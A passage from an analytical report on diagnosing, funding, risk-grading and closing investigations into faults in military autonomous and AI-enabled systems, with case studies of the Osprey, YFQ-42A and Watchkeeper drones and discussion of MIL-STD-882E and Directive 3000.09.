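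This protection requires many trials. Li and colleagues tried their method on about 5,000 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The chance of an unseen kind of failure was initially around 15 per cent, and the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that it had fallen below 10 per cent. When an AI model labelled most of the failures, people had to check only 896 sessions, but the total number of sessions needed rose to 8,943. Li and colleagues proved that if the true chance is very close to the threshold, any valid method may take arbitrarily long to stop.

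A navy cannot send a boat to sea 3,000 times to establish that one trip in ten might still go wrong in a new way. It could simulate that many trips, but the guarantee would hold only for the simulated conditions. Li and colleagues require test cases that match the mix of conditions in service or differ from it in a known way, and an enemy can change that mix overnight. The result also depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. The method ignores severity, so a very rare failure that sinks a ferry counts the same as an equally rare one that scratches the paint. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

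A related measure in *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows where the training data is thin by estimating the share of real use that falls in conditions with fewer than a chosen number of examples. For the drone's image classifier, suppose that share is 20 per cent, and that the classifier is right 98 per cent of the time in familiar conditions and 60 per cent in the others. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 60, or about 90 per cent, but testing it only in familiar conditions would give 98 per cent.

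The size of the blind spot depends on how finely the engineers divide the conditions. Pal and colleagues sorted movement data from wearable sensors by activity alone, which gave 14 conditions. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind spot grew each time, and with even finer categories, about 95 per cent of use fell in conditions with fewer than five examples. A contractor could shrink the figure by merging "early evening" with "noon", and engineers could enlarge it by treating every degree of the sun's height as a separate condition. The two sides should therefore agree on the categories before anyone counts the examples.

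A high figure from any of these methods is a good reason to keep testing, but a low figure is only a weak reason to stop, particularly if the failures that matter are rare and deadly.

### Who should pay

Even a small first stage needs money that is available on the day of the event, before officials have agreed which appropriation applies. One source is a reserve that the programme office does not control. As a civilian example, Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the NTSB an emergency fund of $2 million for accident investigations and allows Congress to maintain it at up to $4 million. The $2 million would pay for one diagnosis of the boat. The board's regular budget, which was $145 million in fiscal 2026, pays for most of its work, so its investigators do not have to ask an airline or a shipping company for money.

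NASA keeps some engineers, as well as some money, outside its programmes. Its Engineering and Safety Center independently tests and analyses high-risk projects, and is part of the agency's technical authority. A military equivalent could send a small team to the boat in the first week without taking anyone from the contractor.

A central fund is an easy target for cuts, because no single programme suffers when it shrinks. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) proposed reducing the budget line for engineering, safety and operations from $1,088 million in 2024 to $620 million in 2026. The cut may not have happened on that scale. According to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026), Congress gave NASA $5.6 billion more for 2026 than the White House requested for 2027, which was almost the same as its request for 2026. The NTSB's *Fiscal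 Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) asks for no new emergency money and proposes to offset rising rent partly by spending less on investigative equipment.

The contractor could pay instead, which would give it a reason to build better logs and test equipment. This seems fair when its own software is at fault, but nobody knows whose fault it is until the diagnosis is finished. A contractor that pays for the inquiry also has an interest in keeping it short and blaming the operator, and it will add the expected cost to its bid. It works better for the navy to pay at first and for the contractor to reimburse it after the technical authority approves the findings, if the fault broke a term of the contract.

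A third arrangement releases money automatically after a defined event, so that nobody has to argue for it in the first week. NASA already requires every centre and programme manager to prepare a mishap plan that covers funding. But somebody still has to declare that the event has happened. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner spacecraft had serious problems on its first flight with a crew. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reports that the costs were more than a hundred times the $2 million threshold for the most serious class of mishap, but NASA did not at first call the event a mishap. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, attributed this to concern for the programme's reputation. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reports that he counted it among the failures of leadership.

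The best arrangement probably combines all three. The safety centre, which has no programme to protect, would declare the event and release money for the first two stages from a reserve. The programme office would pay for later stages, where the sums are large enough to justify an argument, and recover the cost from the contractor when the contract allows. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is no agreement on whether repeats of one AI failure count as one incident or several. For funding, it makes sense to release the money once per fault and add evidence from later events to the same case, because a common fault could otherwise drain the reserve.

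The reserve need not be large. Suppose the safety centre finds 30 faults a year that could kill someone. At the boat's prices, replaying all 30 would cost $6 million. Bench tests for ten of them would add $8 million, for a total of $14 million a year.

### A model stopping rule

Investigations often stop when they reach a round number of weeks or dollars. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) describes the same habit among people who search large collections of documents, who often use an effort budget in place of the value of looking further. A budget limit is still useful if reaching it leads to a decision. The engineers, the programme office and the commander could sign the following rule for the boat before the first stage begins.

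The investigation ends when one of these conditions is met:

1. The engineers can make the boat swerve, and stop it swerving, by changing conditions they named in advance, and an engineer from outside the team has repeated the result.
2. No result of the next stage would change which repair the navy orders or how it uses the boat.
3. The next stage would cost more than its answer is worth under every estimate that the outside reviewer considers reasonable. If the fault could kill someone, the technical authority must also agree that the remaining risk is within the limit set at the start.
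4. The work has reached $2 million or eight weeks, and the programme office has refused further money in writing. A named senior official must then sign a risk acceptance that lists the causes still open.

Once the work reaches the limit in the fourth condition, the office has five working days to decide. If the office misses that deadline, the reserve pays for one more stage and the boat stays under its current restrictions. Without this default, an official could end the investigation by leaving the request unanswered. The case reopens if the boat swerves again, if the contractor changes the steering software, or if another system with the same software shows similar behaviour.

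The third condition favours the engineers when the decision is close. With lost readiness between $1 million and $2 million, the boat's test is worth its cost under some reasonable estimates but not others, so the work would continue. Commanders may object, but continuing by mistake costs a known sum, whereas stopping by mistake is hard to reverse once the team has dispersed and the company has replaced the software.

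### Signs of starvation and drift

A funder can let an investigation run short of resources without cancelling it. For example, the commander may keep postponing the engineers' time on the boat, the contractor may replace its best specialist with a junior one, or approvals may take longer than the tests. The clearest sign is that the question has been narrowed to fit the budget, as when "why did the boat swerve?" becomes "does the new version swerve on the saved data?" The monthly report should therefore print the original question beside the current one, and give the number of days the team worked and the number it spent waiting for money, people or the boat.

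An investigation is drifting when it has enough money but isn't getting closer to an answer. The engineers add possible causes to the list without ruling any out, or they repeat a test with small variations because they know how to run it. In every report, they estimate that they will finish in another six weeks. If the file of estimates shows that two stages in a row have barely changed the probability of any cause, the outside reviewer should ask the team to design a different kind of test or explain why the next one will do better. Some faults remain unexplained after two good tests, so the team should review the plan before considering whether to close the case.

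## Using, restricting or withdrawing the system while the cause is unknown

In the first few days, while the engineers are still trying to find out why the boat swerved, the commander has to decide what to do with the other boats that run the same software. The commander can withdraw them, limit where and how they sail, assign people to watch them, go back to an earlier version of the software, or keep using them as before.

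### Five choices and what they cost

| Choice | Cost to readiness | Effect on the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the boats | No boats for any mission | Engineers can borrow boats easily but get no new data from service |
| Limit area, speed or time of day | Some missions become impossible | Data keeps arriving, but only from the permitted conditions |
| Add a human check | Takes people from other work | Each correction is evidence, if somebody records it |
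| Revert to an earlier version | Loses newer functions and may bring back old faults | Helps to show whether an update introduced the fault |
| Carry on | None until an accident | Most data, if the boats record it |

Withdrawing the system protects people best, but engineers may then wait longer for the fault to recur. If the boats swerve once in 40 trips on average, ten boats making two trips a day will produce a swerve about every two days. Engineers running one boat four times a day would wait about ten days for each swerve. The delay matters less once they can reproduce the swerve on saved data.

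While the cause is unknown, limiting the possible harm is safer than trying to avoid the suspected trigger. Keeping the boats 200 metres from crewed vessels helps whatever the cause, but sailing only when the sun is high does not help if the cause was a late radio message. The commander should enforce the 200-metre distance through route plans and the other vessels' crews, because the software that made the boat swerve may also fail to follow a distance rule.

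A boat travelling at 30 knots covers 200 metres in about 13 seconds, so a supervisor with a stop button has that long to notice a swerve and react. This is realistic for someone watching one boat but probably not for someone watching six. Staff numbers limit human checks on image software. If a force processes 5,000 targets a day and a second analyst spends three minutes on each, the checks take 250 hours and require about 31 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Checking only the 200 targets that go forward to a strike list takes ten hours.

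An earlier software version has a longer record, but its makers had some reason to replace it, and it may swerve too. Engineers who have saved both versions can run them on the same data. If only the newer one swerves, they can concentrate on what changed between them.

A company that finds a fault in its AI system may not be free to withdraw the system. In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, it restricts vendors' power to "disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reports that a vendor with safety concerns cannot pull a deployed model on its own, so it has to persuade an official to act. The restriction does help investigators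 by limiting a company's freedom to replace the version they are studying.

### How the American standard grades a hazard

The navy needs a risk acceptance to keep the boats at sea with a known hazard, and the hazard's grade determines who can sign it. American engineers grade hazards under the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, lists an amended version dated 27 September 2023.

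Engineers first choose a severity category for the accident that the hazard could cause. A catastrophic accident kills someone, disables someone totally and permanently, or costs $10 million or more. A critical one causes permanent partial disability, puts at least three people in hospital or costs at least $1 million. A marginal one makes someone miss a day of work or does at least $100,000 of damage, and anything less is negligible. Unlike mishap classes, which depend on the harm an event caused, these categories depend on the harm that could happen, so a near miss can be rated catastrophic.

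The engineers then choose a probability level and read off the risk.

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
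| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the department's long-standing acquisition rules, only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high risk. The executive above the programme manager can accept a serious risk, and the programme manager a medium or low one. A representative of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

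### Arguing the swerve down

A collision could kill the launch's crew, so the swerve's severity is catastrophic. Its probability is much harder to estimate. If the boat made 40 trips in its four days and swerved once, the true rate could be anywhere from about one trip in 1,600 to one in eight, at 95 per cent confidence. Only some swerves would end in a collision.

Officials with no data on frequency must rely on the verbal descriptions, according to slides from NDIA, an American defence-industry association. These descriptions leave a lot of room for argument. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 2 per cent each year, the figure invented earlier, and that the accident would be fatal. Over ten years, the chance for one boat is about 18 per cent, which sounds "unlikely but possible", so the risk is rated serious. A fleet of 20 such boats would have about four fatal accidents in that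 time. Under the standard's wording for whole fleets, an accident that will occur several times is occasional, so the risk is rated high. It is also rated high under an appendix with example figures, which counts any chance above 10 per cent as frequent.

If nobody has estimated even the 2 per cent, the programme office can point out that the boat swerved once and hurt no one, and call an accident improbable. The risk is then rated medium, and the programme manager can sign for it alone. An engineer who doubts this rating should reply that, according to the slides, improbable generally means less than one in a million. If that figure applies to each trip, the navy would need about three million trips without an accident to support it at 95 per cent confidence, which would take twenty boats 41 years at ten trips a day each.

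A better rule would be to assign an undiagnosed fault the highest probability level that the evidence does not rule out, and to lower that level as results arrive. This would give the programme office a reason to pay for the first tests. It would also send many odd events to senior officials, who might start signing without reading, so the rule should apply only to faults that could kill someone.

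### Grading software by its control

The standard has a separate method for software, whose failure rate engineers can seldom estimate from past data. Another NDIA presentation quotes the standard's instruction that a software assessment "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability". Engineers instead combine severity with the software's degree of control.

Software can have one of five levels of control. Autonomous software controls dangerous equipment, and nobody can intervene in time. Semi-autonomous software leaves time for a person or an independent safeguard to intervene. "Redundant fault tolerant" software needs someone or something else to complete its commands, and has several independent safeguards. Influential software only gives safety-related information to decision-makers. Software at the fifth level has no effect on safety.

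NDIA also describes an index, based on the severity of a possible accident and the software's autonomy, that sets the required safety work. If an accident could be catastrophic and the software is autonomous or semi-autonomous, the programme office must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If it leaves this work unfinished, it must record the software's contribution as a high risk, even if it considers a failure such as the swerve improbable.

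The office can still argue about how much control the software has. If it persuades others that the boat has enough independent safeguards, unfinished work counts only as a serious risk. The image classifier that mistook a lorry for a rocket launcher might count as "influential" because an analyst makes the decision, which would make unfinished work a medium risk. The analyst's presence lowers the grade even if the analyst has only a few seconds per label and nearly always agrees with the software. The engineers can test whether analysts catch the software's errors by slipping 50 labels they know are false into a normal day's work. If the analysts catch only 30, the office should not count them as a reliable safeguard.

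The method also fits learned components poorly. A contractor could analyse every line of the classifier's code and complete all the required work without learning why it mistakes pipes in low sun for a launcher, because the fault is in the weights. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022), which announced new guidance, one of the department's engineering directors conceded that safety and test techniques "will need to advance".

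### Directive 3000.09 after a change or a failure

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets extra rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed vessels, so it would apply to the boat only if the navy armed it. The directive may also exclude software that suggests targets in a command post, depending on whether officials treat the software as part of a weapon.

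Most duties after fielding arise when the weapon is changed. After the weapon passes its initial operational test, the service must test any further change to make sure critical safety features still work. The department's chief operational tester can require extra tests of any new operating state, and a larger change may require testing the whole weapon again. An autonomous weapon that needed senior officials' approval needs it again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Retraining a learned component might require new approval, but the directive doesn't define "substantially".

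The directive imposes fewer duties after a failure. The department's definition of a failure includes confusing controls, jamming and unexpected situations, and is much wider than the one the Navy used for the *John S. McCain*. The service must monitor the weapon for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must also check before fielding that engineers can reprogram them quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The department's AI principles require a means of switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the directive does not require anyone to switch the system off after a failure or to find the cause. A service must test any repair it makes, but it may not have to test anything if it leaves the fault alone and nothing else has changed.

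When there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals but not the testing rules. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress now requires the department to report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

The Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year. No new version appears to be public. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the danger if the revision speeds up fielding or "compresses" testing. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that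 an enemy might deliberately make hastily fielded systems cause friendly fire or civilian deaths so that host countries close their bases to American forces.

### The Osprey's unresolved risks

The V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft, stayed in use while known risks remained unresolved. In November 2023, a gearbox driving one of the rotors on an Air Force Osprey failed, and the aircraft crashed off Japan, killing all eight people aboard. The US military grounded the whole fleet for more than three months, then resumed flying while engineers continued to work on the gearbox. For a time, it kept the aircraft within about half an hour of somewhere to land.

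GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), by the congressional auditors who had examined the Patriot failure at Dhahran, reports four fatal Osprey accidents since 2022, with 20 deaths. Moldafsky (2026), a GAO director, told Congress in testimony also titled *Osprey Aircraft* that the Marine Corps averaged 8.58 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal 2015–2022 and 13.93 in the next two years. The Air Force's rate rose from 50.58 to 88.74. The later rates are based on only 18 accidents, so chance may explain part of the increases.

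By June 2025 the programme office had closed 45 of the 79 risks it had identified in the Osprey and its systems since 2010. Six of the other 34 were general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes, which officials had accepted for the life of the programme. The remaining 28 were specific to the Osprey, and all were graded serious or medium. Their median age was about nine years, which would span four two-year commands. Seventeen had been unresolved for between six and 14 years.

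Officials in the programme office and the services gave GAO several reasons. The engineering solutions were difficult, and funding priorities shifted during the work. The offices that controlled the money did not always agree to pay, and nobody continuously reviewed the plans and deadlines for each risk. The services also struggled to spare aircraft for modification. GAO adds that the fixes were expensive and had to suit three services with fleets of very different sizes.

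Naval Air Systems Command, which manages the Navy's aircraft programmes, began its own review of the Osprey two months before the crash off Japan and published it in December 2025. The command's data showed that only one other Navy or Marine Corps aircraft had more unresolved risks of a catastrophic accident, and that the Osprey's risks had gone unresolved for longer on average than any other's. In 2024 the command and the programme office began assigning each proposed fix an owner, a completion date and a source of funding. Moldafsky told Congress that these plans left out the Air Force's work, as well as risks from maintenance and crew training.

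Closing the 28 risks might not have prevented the crashes. Of the 242 causes that investigators reported for serious accidents, 138 were human error in operating the aircraft and 73 were failures of parts or systems. Officials told GAO that the two often occur together. Both occurred in the crash off Japan, where the crew kept flying despite several warnings of metal fragments in the gearbox. The accident investigation found that the programme office had not passed on its earlier assessments of gearbox risks, so the services had less chance to adapt their guidance and training. The department accepted all five of GAO's recommendations, but in July 2026 GAO still listed every one as open.

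The comparison with AI holds well for how institutions behave, since somebody must also keep paying for work on an old risk in a learned component, but it holds less well for the engineering. Replacing gearboxes across more than 400 aircraft takes years, but a company can send new software to every boat in a day, so officials have less excuse for a nine-year delay. Frequent updates also make it easier to mark an old risk as closed without resolving it. Gearboxes wear at different rates and may give warning by shedding metal, whereas copies of the software share a fault from the day they are installed.

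An AI risk can also remain unresolved because nobody is collecting the data needed to assess it. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six of the projects had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. As of February, the office that helps to teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

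### The commander's case in war

In war a commander can sometimes justify using a faulty system without knowing how likely the fault is, because the alternative is much worse. For example, a base might face ten attack drones a night. Its automated air defence would stop nine of them, while soldiers aiming guns by hand would stop five. If one person dies for every five drones that get through, switching the system off would cause an average of 0.8 more deaths a night. The system has a fault that could make it shoot down a friendly aircraft with five people aboard. This would have to happen about one night in six to kill as many people as switching the system off. After 30 nights without such an error, the commander can be 95 per cent confident that it happens on fewer than one night in ten, and has good reason to leave the system on.

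A commander may argue against withdrawing the system by comparing the deaths the fault could cause with the deaths that could occur if the system were withdrawn. That comparison makes the argument much stronger than the January 2026 memorandum's general preference for speed. Engineers may find this argument hard to answer, since they study the fault and the commander also sees what happens without the system.

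A commander can usually restrict the system instead of switching it off. Suppose it still stops eight drones when an operator must approve each shot. Full automation then saves only 0.2 more lives a night than operator approval, so an error one night in 25 would cancel the benefit. To show that errors are rarer than that, the commander would need about 75 nights without one, rather than 30. On nights without an attack, full automation saves nobody. A commander should therefore compare continued use with the best restricted use. These estimates also depend on the coming nights resembling the past ones, which they won't if the enemy learns to trigger the fault or if many more friendly aircraft start using the route. American forces faced a decision about continued use in 2003, and kept using Patriot after it had shot down a friendly aircraft.

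Sometimes an operator has no time to approve each shot. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revised American targeting doctrine from April 2026, which suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If attacks do become too fast for human approval, the commander has a stronger case for keeping the system in use, but it would also run without an operator who might catch its errors.

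### Terms for carrying on

Continued use is defensible if a named person signs a temporary authorization, the diagnosis is already funded, and the operators know about the fault.

The risk should be graded using the highest probability that the evidence allows, and the official required for that grade should sign. When the signatory or the commander leaves, the successor should sign within a week or impose restrictions. This rule would have forced a new decision on an Osprey risk several times in nine years. People outside the unit may bear much of the danger, as the friendly aircrew do at the imaginary base, so an officer responsible for them should also agree.

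Thirty days is a reasonable first limit on permission to keep using a system with a fault that could kill someone. When the permission expires, the system should switch to its most restricted workable mode rather than shut down, since it could be in the middle of an attack, and the decision should go one level up. Hegseth's memorandum on defences against drones, signed on 28 September 2026, offers a partial model. According to the department's summary, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, it provides for interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. Engineers who can't explain a fault may be unable to show that its risk is low or manageable.

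Two other terms of the memorandum favour continued use. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A near miss can reveal an existing risk in an unchanged system, so it should also be grounds for a new review. The exact terms may have changed since, as *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department issued a corrected copy in November.

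The next stage of diagnosis should be funded before an official signs the risk acceptance. Otherwise the official is accepting the risk until the budget office funds the work, whatever date is on the form. The plan should also reserve what the engineers need from the force, such as one boat for two days a week and the logs from all the others.

Operators need specific instructions even when the cause is unknown. The warning about "very long run times" at Dhahran was too vague for the crews to act on. A useful notice to the boat's supervisors would say that the boat swerved without warning once in 40 trips, that engineers suspect a late radio message or low sun but have confirmed neither, and that the boat must stay 200 metres from crewed vessels. It would tell them to press stop at the first unexpected turn and then save the recording. The crews of nearby launches should get the same notice,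 since the boat might hit them.

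## Showing that the fix works and closing the case

Once the engineers have found the cause and developed a repair, somebody must decide whether the repair works well enough to lift the restrictions. Commanders and programme offices are usually keen to lift them. If the fault was rare, a few uneventful trips prove very little, even though they can look like proof.

### The YFQ-42A returns to flight

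The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is building for the US Air Force to fly beside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. On 6 April 2026, one crashed shortly after taking off from the company's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics paused flight tests the same day and, in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), promised to establish the root cause.

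General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the crash together. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". An autopilot uses the aircraft's weight and balance to calculate how far to move the control surfaces, so a wrong figure can make it steer too sharply or too weakly. General Atomics changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the change. Flights resumed on 20 May, about six weeks after the crash.

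This autopilot is separate from the aircraft's "AI pilot". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flying, while other software chooses manoeuvres from an operator's broad directions. Neither the company nor the Air Force has described the autopilot as a learned component, so the case is a better guide to how officials close an investigation than to how engineers diagnose learned behaviour.

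At the Berlin air show, David Alexander, who runs the division that builds the aircraft, said the company's standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 sorties, but on long-endurance drones that never turn hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot for a fighter's manoeuvres. "We've only got like 43 flights on that autopilot," he told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. He said the company had found and fixed the problem, and added, "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick."

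The Air Force could wait for the YFQ-42A because it had a rival design, Anduril's YFQ-44A, which its airmen flew in an exercise the week of the crash. A second supplier lets a programme office diagnose a fault without stopping the programme, but it puts more pressure on the company whose aircraft is grounded. The Air Force planned to make its production decision by the end of September. It ordered both aircraft in June, four weeks after the YFQ-42A's return, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*.

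Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, said that the response to the mishap showed the value of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*. That argument is reasonable for testing an uncrewed prototype over a desert, but it gets weaker as the aircraft enters production, because any remaining fault then spreads to a growing fleet that flies beside people.

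The public statements reveal little about the depth of the review. They don't say whether the autopilot received wrong figures or miscalculated from correct ones, two faults that would need different repairs. They also don't say how many fuel and weapon loads the engineers tested, or whether the old software reproduced the crash in simulation. The review may have covered all of this without the public knowing, since American safety analyses are normally confidential. Outsiders know that officials identified a specific error and accepted a repair, but they can't judge how good the evidence was.

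### What 43 clean flights would show

Suppose that all 43 flights had gone well and that they were independent, meaning that the result of one did not affect the chance of failure on another. If each flight has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of 43 flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)^43. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 6.7 per cent, which is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. An aircraft that failed on one flight in 20 would still complete 43 flights without a failure about 11 per cent of the time.

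| Flights without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 43 | 6.7 per cent |
| 100 | 3.0 per cent |
| 299 | 1.0 per cent |
| 2,995 | 0.1 per cent |

For more than about 30 flights, dividing three by the number of flights gives nearly the same answer. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 clean flights, or five months for an aircraft that flies twice a day.

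The YFQ-42A's actual record is worse, because one flight ended in a crash. If the 43 flights include that crash and no other failure, the upper limit is about 10.6 per cent. This figure covers flights with both the old software and the repaired version. Only flights made after the change test the repair directly, and neither Alexander nor the Air Force has disclosed how many there were. If there were ten and none failed, the upper limit for the repaired software would be 26 per cent.

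When closing a case, it is often more useful to ask how likely the same clean run would be if the repair had done nothing. The swerving boat's fault appeared about once in 40 trips. At that rate, the boat would have a 78 per cent chance of making ten trips without a swerve after a useless repair. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes 119 trips. Ten boats each making two trips a day could complete them in six days, but one boat making four a day would need a month. A single swerve is also too little evidence to rule out a true rate of one in 200 trips. At that lower rate, the chance of 119 clean trips after a useless repair would be more than half.

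The test flights must also resemble flights in service. Forty-three flights in calm desert air, all with similar fuel loads, would be weak evidence that the fix works on a gusty day with missiles aboard.

### When fewer flights are enough

Engineers who understand the mechanism can trigger the fault instead of waiting for it to appear by chance. Suppose they find that delaying a radio message by two seconds makes the boat swerve on half its trips with the old software. If the repair were useless, the boat would have only about a 3 per cent chance of making five trips with the same delay and never swerving. Five trips without a swerve can therefore replace the 119 needed without the delay. The engineers should also test the old software on the same day, because if the boat doesn't swerve with that either, something about the test has changed.

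Simulation can cover many more conditions than test flights can, so the YFQ-42A's engineers could simulate thousands of take-offs with different fuel loads, weapons and balance, then fly a few of the most extreme. Firing a missile also tests the repaired calculation harder than a routine flight does, because the release suddenly makes the aircraft lighter and may shift its balance. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, reports that by the end of November the aircraft had fired one from its internal weapons bay, after earlier flights with inert weapons to check its handling, but this is only one trial.

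A simulator is convincing only if it reproduces the original accident with the old software. It also needs to get the quantity that went wrong from a source independent of the autopilot. If the simulator and the autopilot use the same wrong formula for the centre of gravity, the simulated aircraft will fly perfectly even though the real one may crash.

Targeted tests cannot replace a long run of flights if the engineers have never managed to trigger the fault, or if the repair changed much more than the faulty part. They can show that one fault no longer appears in certain conditions, but not that failures of all kinds occur on fewer than one flight in a hundred. A commander who needs that assurance still needs about 300 flights. Engineers may also know one trigger and miss another that leads to the same dangerous action, as seems to have happened with a British drone.

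### Watchkeeper's false landings

Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone that Thales UK built for the British Army. It weighs up to half a tonne and lands itself. Crashes wrecked five of the 54 aircraft between 2014 and 2018, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019).

The Defence Safety Authority's *Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the inquiry into the second loss, describes how the aircraft's computer determined that it had landed. The aircraft's forerunner, the Hermes 450, had a mechanical switch on the landing gear. Some of those switches had failed, and rough airstrips could damage them, so Thales relied on a calculation instead. When laser altimeters showed that the aircraft was within a metre of the ground, the computer started checking for the jolt and the downward movement of the nose that normally accompany a landing. Once it registered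 a landing, it moved the tail surfaces to press the nose wheel onto the runway, a command that would put the aircraft into a dive if given in the air.

On 16 October 2014, the crew of the Watchkeeper drone WK031 selected "master override", which stops the computer from abandoning a landing, because they worried that a wet runway in Wales would make the altimeters misread. Turbulence then made the computer sense a touchdown that had not happened, FlightGlobal reported. The inquiry found that the computer had worked "as designed but not as intended". Air Marshal Dick Garwood, who headed the Defence Safety Authority, called its logic "not fit for purpose", according to IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*.

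The Army resumed flying in March 2015. On 2 November, WK006 returned to Boscombe Down, an airfield in southern England, in fog. The computer abandoned two landings, so the crew selected master override for the third. At 23 feet, about seven metres, the nose pitched down 35 degrees and the aircraft hit the runway.

Master override could make a false touchdown more likely. If the computer detected a problem with the altimeters while the override was on, it started checking for a touchdown at 20 metres instead of one. WK006 pitched down well above one metre but within the 20-metre window. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reported that the panel thought flying with the flawed logic still carried an "undefined safety risk" unless somebody could show that no other conditions would produce a false touchdown.

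WK031 and WK006 therefore appear to have shared a mechanism, although WK031 flew in turbulence and WK006 in fog. A warning confined to turbulence would not have protected WK006. Watchkeeper had a switch on its nose wheel, but the computer used it only to keep the laser and radar off on the ground, not to confirm a landing.

Garwood had asked the WK006 panel to look for similarities with WK031, "but not to further investigate known issues". This avoids repeating the same diagnosis, but it is safe only if somebody has resolved the known issues. The WK006 report includes a small one that nobody had resolved. A note under its list of landing overrides says that two of them were swapped and calls this "a known problem". Outsiders could not have checked how the WK031 findings had been handled, because Britain did not publish *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV)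 accident* (2016) until nine months after WK006 crashed.

The later losses do not clearly repeat the false touchdown. WK042 fell into the sea off Wales on 3 February 2017 while its crew was testing de-icing equipment, according to The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017). Janes reports a different mechanism, in which ice in the airspeed probe disrupted the flight controls until the aircraft stalled. WK043 crashed in the same area seven weeks later, while the WK042 panel was still at work. The panel did not submit its findings until April 2018, according to the covering note to the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019).

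Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* attributes the loss of WK043 to computer failure, with inadequate training contributing. That description is too broad to show whether WK043 shared a fault with any drone lost earlier. In June 2018, WK050 landed beyond its planned touchdown point and hit a tree near a school. WK031 and WK006 were also lost while landing, but they dived onto the runway rather than overshooting it, so the crashes may have had different causes.

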